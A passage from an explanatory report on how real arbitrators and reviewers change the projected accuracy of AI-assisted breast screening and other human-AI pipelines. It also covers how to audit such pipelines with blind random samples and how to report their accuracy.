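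Kelly and colleagues did not simulate the arbitrators' decisions. They counted the cancers that would reach arbitration or go straight to further tests, which assumes that arbitrators would recall every cancer they reviewed. Counted this way, replacing the second reader with AI raised detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. The AI pathway found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. The first reader was the same person in both pathways, so only the AI had recalled those 231 cancers. In their abstract, Kelly and colleagues report the 17.7% as an increase in detection without mentioning arbitration, although they make clear in the text that the figure comes before that step.

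### What real arbitrators decided

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion study by Warren and colleagues (2026), supplied the missing decisions for two of the same services, both in London. It used the same AI, and Google researchers took part in both studies. After exclusions, the study included 45,602 women, most of them screened in 2016. Of these, 723 had a cancer diagnosed within 39 months: 352 screen-detected, 136 interval and 235 next-round.

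The human arm combined the recorded decisions of the two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Centre 1 sent only disagreements to arbitration, while centre 2 sent every recall by either reader. The two arms produced 8,732 arbitrations, which 22 accredited readers carried out in pairs. They saw the current scan, any earlier one and the first reader's notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes around the areas the AI marked as suspicious. Because the readers arbitrated the human arm afresh too, any effect of working in a study should apply to both arms.

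The table counts a woman as recalled before arbitration if either reader recalled her.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
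| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The AI arm had 70 more cancers than the human arm before arbitration (473 against 403) and nine more after it (356 against 347). Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI did not lead to earlier detection.

The AI did no measurable harm either. The study mainly tested whether the AI arm was *non-inferior*, meaning no more than five percentage points worse than the human arm, and it met that standard easily. Its sensitivity was 1.2 points higher (95% interval −0.7 to 3.2), and its specificity was 0.3 points higher. This is somewhat encouraging for a hospital that only wants to save reading time without missing more cancers.

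The human arm scores 100% by definition, because screen-detected cancers are those that the original readers and arbitrators found. The new arbitrators did not recall 26 of those 352 women, whom the original process had recalled. They may have been less careful because no patient was at risk, or the cases may have been close calls on which arbitrators differ. Either way, a simulation that reuses old arbitration decisions misses this variation.

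### Comparison with a perfect arbitrator

A perfect arbitrator would have kept every cancer and dismissed every false alarm. Warren and colleagues do not calculate that result, but their figures allow it. Sensitivity in the AI arm would have stayed at 65.4%, 16 points above the realised 49.2%. Specificity would have been about 99% instead of 96.8%. (It would not reach 100% because, at centre 1, women whom both readers recalled skip arbitration.)

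The human arm would also have done better with a perfect arbitrator, but only by about eight points. Assuming perfect arbitration therefore distorts the comparison between the two arms as well as each arm's results. The AI arm finds 2.6% more cancers than the human arm with real arbitrators and 17% more with perfect ones. The 17% figure is almost exactly what Kelly and colleagues projected from all five services.

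The arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls: 13 screen-detected cancers, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The paper's detection rates imply that the AI had recalled about 332 women with screen-detected cancers and about 105 with interval or next-round cancers, so the arbitrators overruled 4% of the recalls for screen-detected cancers and 76% of those for later cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of healthy women (74%), so they dismissed its recalls about as often when a woman was diagnosed with cancer later as when she stayed healthy. A single false-correction rate h would hide the difference between the 4% and the 76%, and all the extra cancers in the projection were interval or next-round cancers.

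The simulated Australian arbitrator's sensitivity of 97.5% looks too high given these results. At centre 2, the real arbitrators recalled about 84% of the screen-detected and interval cancers that reached them in the AI arm, even though they also saw the easier cases that both readers had recalled. The weak step was applying the Australian rate to cases that only an AI had recalled, because it came from cases in which at least one radiologist had seen something suspicious. The cruder rule of Sharma and colleagues, which gives the AI no credit for cancers that both readers missed, came closer to the actual detection results.

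Distrust of the AI is one possible reason for the dismissals. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with 48% of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm. By the end, 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, the second-lowest of five options. Only one of the 22 had used such a tool before. But the interval and next-round cancers were hard to accept whoever had recalled them. The arbitrators dismissed about 59% of those that reached them in the human arm, compared with 75% in the AI arm.

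The AI had also marked only the wrong places in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was known. Scoring by whole case counts these as correct recalls, but an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue at the marked spot had good reason to reject them. Without those 36, the perfect arbitrator's sensitivity falls from 65.4% to about 60%. In another 20 cases the AI had marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have made the right mark less convincing. Three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier scans, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the AI did not use. An area that had looked the same three years before may therefore have seemed harmless to the arbitrators.

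A more basic objection to the perfect-arbitrator comparison is that many of these cancers may not have been recognisable at screening, and some probably did not exist yet. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed 46 screening examinations knowing that a cancer had later appeared. They found no sign of it in 19 (41%) and only slight, non-specific signs in another nine. A reader would have had a fair chance of catching the other 18 (39%), though hindsight probably makes this figure too high. The examinations were three-dimensional, unlike those in the UK study, so the share there may differ somewhat.

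The reply explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The AI recalled 27% of the women with interval cancers and only 7% of the healthy women, so the scans of the women with interval cancers contained some information about the disease. Even when the AI also had to mark the right place, it found 16% of interval cancers, compared with the 8.8% still recalled after arbitration.

The arbitrators could not tell which of the AI's recalls were correct. If they had accepted the 2,400 they overruled, sensitivity would have risen from 49% to 62%, but specificity would have fallen from 96.8% to about 91.7%. The programme would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each extra cancer detected. It was therefore reasonable to dismiss a recall when nothing visible supported it, and no realistic arbitrator could have reached the perfect result. Better information might narrow the gap. Warren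 and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence in each marked area, letting it use earlier scans, and telling readers afterwards which of its recalls turned out to be cancer.

### The workload projection

The workload figures came much closer to the simulations. Sharma and colleagues had projected that the arbitration rate would rise from 3.3% to 12.3% and that human workload would fall by 30% to 45%. In the study with real arbitrators, arbitrations rose by 142% at centre 1 (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at centre 2 (from 2,558 to 3,125). Centre 2 had less room for an increase because it already arbitrated every recall. Across both centres, arbitrations rose by 53%, compared with the 60% increase that Kelly and colleagues simulated at five services.

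This agreement is less impressive than it looks. Whether a case goes to arbitration depends on the first reader and the AI, and in every one of these studies both opinions came from stored scans and records, so the arbitrators could not affect the number of arbitrations. The studies could have timed the arbitrations, but none reports doing so. Both UK papers assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, based on averages of 132 and 25 seconds in a study published in 2005.

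On that assumption, Warren and colleagues report that reading time fell by 36% at centre 1, 44% at centre 2 and 40% overall. These percentages appear to be the time saved divided by the time the human arm spent on first and second readings, excluding its arbitration time. With arbitration counted on both sides, the saving is about 34%. It drops to 31% after adding the human readings of scans that the AI could not process. Kelly and colleagues, who count all of this, give 32%.

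The saving depends heavily on how long an arbitration is assumed to take. If it took ten times as long as a reading, the saving would be about 20%. Arbitrating a case that only an AI has recalled might well take longer than settling a disagreement between colleagues, since the panel has to work out what prompted the recall.

### A silent trial in London

Stored scans also cannot show how the AI will perform on new ones. Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the system alongside normal screening at the same two London services. It read 9,266 women's scans within minutes, but its results did not affect anyone's care. The team had set the AI's thresholds on older scans and wanted its recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first human reader's.

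After about two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its recall rate had been about 8% in the retrospective sample from these services. After the team raised the thresholds, the rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, two points above the human reader's, but only to 10% at the second, more than five points above.

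The AI ranked scans by risk as well as before, but the thresholds were wrong. One likely cause was a newer model of mammography machine. In the retrospective data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on that model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more specific since 2016, so the same AI's decisions now differed from theirs more often.

A service that had used the 2016 scans to decide how many arbitrators to hire could therefore have been short of staff from the first week. The trial adds no evidence about the arbitrators' decisions, because none of the AI's recalls reached them. It also included only 73 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity with any precision.

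### Screening with AI in Germany and Sweden

In two much larger studies, AI influenced real decisions. In the German PRAIM study, the software described earlier labelled some scans as normal and warned radiologists when they were about to clear a scan it had rated highly suspicious. Between July 2021 and February 2023, the programme screened 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with AI support. According to the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.7 per 1,000 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

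This nearly equals the 17.7% projected in the UK, but only by coincidence. The German programme kept both human readers and gave them advice from the AI, whereas the UK simulation removed one reader and assumed that arbitrators would accept every cancer the AI found. PRAIM's result shows that people can make use of an AI's findings, at least when it prompts them during their own reading. It is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the women whose scans they read with it may have differed from the rest. The study's leader, Katalinic, told Inside Precision Medicine that his team's simulations suggest AI could replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for scans it labels as normal. PRAIM did not test this projection.

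The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence because it assigned women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main outcome for about 106,000 women. Half had standard double reading. For the other half, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*).

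Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5%) than without (73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports a 44% reduction in reading workload, with 6.4 cancers per 1,000 found at screening with AI and 5.0 without.

The Australian simulation had underestimated a similar design. It projected that sending most women to a single reader would lower sensitivity from 79.8% to 77.2%, assuming that the AI's marks did not affect the readers. When the simulated readers corrected their decisions in 15% of the cases where the AI rightly disagreed, the design matched double reading. The readers in MASAI evidently gained more than that. The populations and AI systems differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but leaving out how people respond to an AI clearly made one projection too high in the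 UK and another too low in Sweden.

MASAI's evidence for earlier detection of dangerous cancers is less certain. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's test of non-inferiority, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it does not establish a reduction. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. Even if the interval cancer rate had not changed, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to about 78%, so they account for most of the improvement. Some of them would otherwise have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. According to the position paper, a real benefit is more likely, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached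 the lymph nodes.

The MASAI trial measured actual accuracy, including the effects of how radiologists reacted to the AI, so its result requires no assumptions about their behaviour. But it did not test AI as a replacement for the second reader, so its success cannot be used to defend the UK projection of 17.7%. Radiologists in MASAI could look at the AI's marks while still forming an opinion, whereas arbitrators in the UK design receive the AI's opinion as a disagreement with a colleague who has already cleared the scan.

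The EDITH trial, which began in England in November 2026, will test both designs. It is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes random assignment by clinic day at about 30 centres, with AI either replacing the second reader or sorting women by risk. The University of Warwick states that a person will read every scan and that the usual human arbitration will settle the final decisions. Arbitrators who overrule an AI second reader will be deciding whether a real patient has further tests, which has not happened before on this scale.

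## Auditing a running pipeline and reporting its accuracy

Few pipelines will go through a randomised trial like MASAI or EDITH, so most teams have to find out during ordinary operation whether they are getting the accuracy they projected. They can't determine this from the pipeline's own records.

Nobody looks again at an accepted case, so an error there usually leaves no trace. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, call such errors "fundamentally unobserved". For a reviewed case, the record contains the reviewer's verdict, but that verdict itself needs checking. In the running example, with c at 80% and h at 5%, the log would record that reviewers changed 625 of 2,000 answers. It would look the same if all 625 changes were right and the reviewers had missed only 75 errors, but final accuracy would then be 96.25% instead of 94.95%.

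### Drawing and weighting the sample

In an audit, independent experts judge a random sample of finished cases again. The procedure is:

1. Choose a period, such as the past month, and separate its accepted cases from its reviewed ones.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Mix the samples together and remove the AI's answers, its confidence scores and the first reviewers' verdicts.
4. Have experts who did not handle the cases the first time decide each one from the original material.
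5. Compare their answers with the pipeline's final answers and calculate each group's error rate.
6. Multiply each error rate by that group's share of all cases, and add the results.

Suppose the auditors find 12 errors in 300 accepted cases (4.0%) and 21 in 200 reviewed cases (10.5%). The pipeline's error rate is then

0.80 × 4.0% + 0.20 × 10.5% = 5.3%,

so final accuracy is 94.7%. The standard error is

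√(0.80² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 300 + 0.20² × 0.105 × 0.895 ÷ 200) = 1.0 point,

which gives a 95% margin of about two points either way, or 92.7% to 96.7%. This rules out the projected 97%. The projection has a margin too, but with 10,000 cases it is only about 0.3 points, and the gap is still larger than the two margins combined.

Pooling the samples would give 33 errors in 500 cases, or an accuracy of 93.4%. This estimate is too low because reviewed cases make up 40% of the audit but only 20% of the pipeline. The weights should be the shares of reviewed and unreviewed cases in the audited period. If the system had started flagging 30% of cases for review, the same two error rates would give an accuracy of about 94.1%.

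The auditors must work blind because they are as open to automation bias as the first reviewers. They also make mistakes, which can be accounted for with the correction for imperfect labels from Choi and colleagues. If auditors accept 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an observed accuracy of 94.7% means a true accuracy of about 96.3%, with a margin of 2.2 points, so the audit could no longer rule out 97%.

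A third expert can settle the cases where an auditor and the pipeline disagree, which removes most false alarms. However, rechecking only those cases biases the accuracy estimate upward, because errors the auditor missed go undetected. A second auditor therefore also needs to check some of the cases where the first auditor and the pipeline agree.

### Finding the cause of a shortfall

Final accuracy in the example is 2.3 points below the projection. Accepted cases account for 0.2 points of the shortfall, since their error rate is 4.0% instead of the projected 3.75%. Reviewed cases account for the other 2.1 points.

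With the AI's stored answers, an auditor can separate the errors reviewers missed from those they introduced. Suppose the AI was wrong on 70 of the 200 reviewed cases. The reviewers corrected 56 of these errors, missed 14, and changed seven of the 130 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 21 wrong answers.

| | Projected | Audit | A worse figure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy on all cases | 90.0% | 89.8% | The model, or harder cases |
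| Share of AI errors flagged | 70% | 69% | The flagging rule |
| Correction rate (c) | 100% | 80% | The reviewers |
| False-correction rate (h) | 0% | 5.4% | The reviewers |

Here the AI and the flagging rule are working almost as projected, and the loss comes from review. The right response would be different if the AI were still 90% accurate but the system flagged only 500 of its 1,000 errors. The error rate on accepted cases would then be 6.25%, and even perfect reviewers could raise final accuracy only to 95%.

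A pipeline can also perform well on average but poorly in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a language-model pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories.

Breaking the results down by reviewer is harder to justify. With ten reviewers, the audit includes only about seven AI errors per reviewer, far too few to judge anyone. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of whether experts were correct to monitor individual workers.

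### Audits in practice

*A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks* (Zhao and Liu, 2025) audits a pipeline that marks which of ten themes appear in each interview passage. Eight language models coded 71 passages, making 5,680 yes-or-no decisions. A risk score based on the models' confidence and disagreement assigned 35% of these decisions to automatic acceptance, 15% to a light check and 50% to full review.

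The researchers then took what they describe as a random 20% of each group. Three trained coders judged these items without knowing which model had produced them, and two senior scholars decided the items on which the coders had no majority. The experts overturned fewer than 5% of the 242 automatically accepted items.

An audit should use a random sample of accepted items, as this one did, but the sample is too small to establish an error rate below 5%. If the experts overturned 12 of the 242 items, the true rate could be as high as 8.5%. The sample would support the claim only if they overturned six or fewer. The items are also not independent. The whole audit covered 1,242 items, but there are only 710 combinations of passage and theme, so some combinations must appear more than once, and all the passages came from four people. The sample sizes are also puzzling, since a fifth of the accepted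 decisions would be about 400, not 242.

Zhao and Liu also gave experts 266 decisions on which the AI and the original human coders disagreed. The experts sided with the AI in 87.6% of them. This is evidence that the human coders made many mistakes, but we can't calculate the pipeline's error rate from it, because it omits cases where the AI and the coders agreed but were both wrong.

Some audits cover only the accepted cases. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) looks for flaws in the 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of checks by language models agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts decided the other 107. Reviewers then blindly judged a sample of 90 of the 1,400, which drew more heavily from the doubtful categories. They found two errors, both among the 25 tasks sampled from a category of 149. The raw error rate is 2.2%, but weighting by category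 size lowers it to 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. The audit left out the experts' 107 decisions. If a tenth of those were wrong, the estimated number of wrong labels would almost double.

Other audits are too small. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) reports that experts confirmed all 24 randomly chosen answers in a set of clinical-trial data. The true error rate could still be almost 12%, so the result only weakly supports the paper's estimate that its labels are about as accurate as double-blind manual ones. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated review of research on human–AI collaboration, the researchers checked 30 papers at each step and more cautiously called this a sanity check. They also had a Claude model audit the work of the pipeline's GPT models. An AI auditor makes large samples practical, but it may share the pipeline's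 errors, so people need to check some of its verdicts too.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a stronger design. Three reviewers independently examined 400 random items from the 6,913 that a pipeline had accepted, without seeing the models' judgements or one another's answers. The researchers corrected the errors found in the audit. Any team should do the same, but correcting a sample does not by itself fix errors in the other 6,513 items.

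Audit results can drastically change a conclusion when a pipeline has several steps. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a study of the use of regulated data in decision-tree models, had a reviewer check 1,000 of 19,405 publications without seeing the AI's labels. It then combined the error rates of the successive steps and multiplied one of its main automated counts by 0.415. Modest errors at each step can produce a correction this large. If each of five steps is right 84% of the time, only about 42% of items come through all five correctly.

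### A schedule for prescription renewals

Utah is testing an AI, made by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how checks should loosen over time. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. Doctronic must also report how often physicians agree with the AI, separately for approvals and denials.

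The schedule covers both accepted and escalated cases, but a fixed percentage is a poor way to set an audit's size. If the system handles 400 renewals in a month, physicians check between 20 and 40. If they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14% with 20 cases or 7% with 40. The physicians also review the AI's decision instead of making their own first, so automation bias could inflate the agreement rate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers score each disagreement for risk. This is useful because it separates harmless differences from dangerous ones.

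TechTarget reported that in the early data, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. According to State of Utah slides, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

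### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for changes in an expert's accuracy over a session. A neural network estimates the expert's current reliability from the case's position in the session and whether the expert got the last checked case right. The system defers more cases to the expert when it estimates that the expert is more reliable.

They tested it with simulated experts in three settings. For everyday photographs, they modeled the experts' accuracy on that of three real annotators over 50 images. For chest X-rays, they modeled it on a radiologist's working week, using a fatigue study whose effects they amplified. For hate speech, they invented three patterns of drift over ten tweets.

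| Setting | Measure | Rule that ignores time | Rule that tracks the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, three annotators | Accuracy | 90.4%, 91.5%, 93.9% | 93.7%, 93.7%, 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays, general and emergency | AUROC | 0.792, 0.774 | 0.836, 0.806 |
| Hate speech, three patterns | Accuracy | 90.7%, 91.1%, 93.0% | 92.1%, 92.5%, 93.9% |

Replaying the three annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest could be due to chance. The X-ray gains are less certain to carry over to a hospital because of the amplified drift.

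Most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. On the photographs, removing all feedback about the expert's answers made results worse by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. A team could therefore gain a good deal by measuring c and h at different times of day and adjusting the review share to match. The audit sample should also cover all shifts.

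This feedback requires somebody to check the expert's answers. A system that rarely defers gets little of it and can't detect when an expert recovers, so Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a few extra cases to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of exploration in its method. In a test on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts, the chance of a random choice fell from one half to about 3%. The method also requires knowing whether each automatic answer was right, which is possible in a real pipeline only through an audit.

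### Adjusting escalation as labels arrive

Two methods from October 2026 change which cases go to people as new human answers come in. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, CARE, which uses each human answer to correct the AI's predictions on similar cases. CARE then recalculates how confident the corrected AI must be for its answer to be accepted without human review. It also sends some cases to people mainly because their answers should improve later predictions.

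The researchers tested CARE on yes-or-no safety questions about driving, hate speech, robots' use of tools and workplace hazards. On the workplace videos, with a 5% limit on errors, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to people, compared with 57.1% for a method that, like that of Jung and colleagues, calibrates the AI's confidence once and never corrects its predictions. Across the experiments, CARE needed 25% to 81% fewer human answers than the alternatives.

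These savings assume a perfect expert, because the data sets' reference labels were used in place of human reviewers. If real reviewers were wrong on 10% of the escalated videos, they would add about 2.2 percentage points to the error rate, and their mistakes would also distort the corrections to the AI. CARE's guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases does not change.

The similarly named CARED, from Zhang, Huang and Jin, drops that second assumption. It labels cells in images of tissue, where the mix of cell types can change abruptly from one region to the next. The method works in batches:

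1. For each cell, the model lists the plausible cell types.
2. If the list has no more than one type, the AI's label stands. Otherwise a pathologist chooses, using the list as a guide.
3. An expert also labels a random 10% of the batch, whatever the lists contain.
4. If the true type is missing from more than 10% of the lists in this random sample, later lists become longer and fewer cells skip review. If it is missing from fewer than 10%, they become shorter.

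In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, each with 61,490 to 150,748 cells, the cumulative error rate stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of cells went without review. The random sample is essential because it includes cells that the AI would otherwise have labelled without review.

The target is a long-run average, so a single region can have a much higher error rate. It also counts errors as a share of all cells, so if 70% of cells skip review, as many as 14% of the accepted labels could be wrong without exceeding the target. In the main tests, measurements of gene activity stood in for the pathologists, so the experiments do not show how mistakes by auditors would affect the method.

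### When to recalculate

Some changes make an old projection unreliable at once:

| Change | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions for it | AI accuracy, flag precision, c and h |
| New threshold, same model | Selective accuracy, flag precision, and c and h on the newly flagged cases |
| New mix of cases | All of these rates, unless reweighting known groups is enough |
| New reviewers, working hours or interface | c and h |

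A new model can affect c and h because its errors may be easier or harder to spot. A new mix of cases can also affect them, through the prevalence effect that Epping and colleagues studied.

Old audits can help test a new model before launch if the auditors recorded the right answer, not just whether the pipeline was wrong. In the example, the team can run the new model on all 500 audited cases and weight the results, counting each accepted case as about 27 cases and each reviewed case as ten. This does not work for free-text answers, because nobody has judged the new model's wording. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) likewise requires experts to evaluate the answers that a rule would release.

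The team should repeat the audit regularly, even when no change is known, because a single audit can easily miss a decline in accuracy. If the error rate on accepted cases doubled from 4% to 8% between two audits of 300 accepted cases each, the difference would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 600 cases in each audit, it would be significant about 83% of the time.

Between audits, the share of cases flagged and the share of answers that reviewers change can give an earlier warning. In the London silent trial, the AI's high recall rate revealed within two weeks that its thresholds were wrong. These figures can show that something has changed, but the team still needs an audit to find out whether accuracy has fallen.

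If a team calculates a new 95% interval every week and acts the first time it excludes the target, it will eventually raise a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems* uses tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. In its experiment on clinical notes, the auditor also learned to sample mostly from the weakest categories. This finds problems quickly, but the team must weight the sample before using it to estimate overall accuracy.

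### What to report

A report of projected accuracy should state its assumptions alongside the result, so that readers can replace any of them. Its interval has to include the uncertainty about accepted cases as well as reviewed ones. In an extreme example from *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), which estimates dollar totals from administrative texts, the rule accepted every text without review in three of 30 trial runs. An interval based only on the texts people had read therefore had zero width in those runs.

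For the running example, a complete report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Review share | 20%, or 2,000 of 10,000 cases a month |
| Staff time | 253 hours a month, including second opinions and cases the AI cannot process |
| AI performance | 90% accurate overall and 96.25% on accepted cases, from 10,000 past cases |
| Correction rate (c) | 80% (69% to 89%), from 70 flagged AI errors in the last audit |
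| False-correction rate (h) | 5.4% (2.2% to 10.8%), from 130 flagged right answers in the same audit |
| Projected accuracy | 94.9% (94.0% to 95.8%), or 97% with perfect experts |
| Sensitivity table | 92.9% to 97.0%, for c from 60% to 100% and h from 0% to 10% |
| Rare classes | Sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval |
| Last audit | November 2026: blind judgement of 300 random accepted and 200 random reviewed cases, final accuracy 94.7% (92.7% to 96.7%) |
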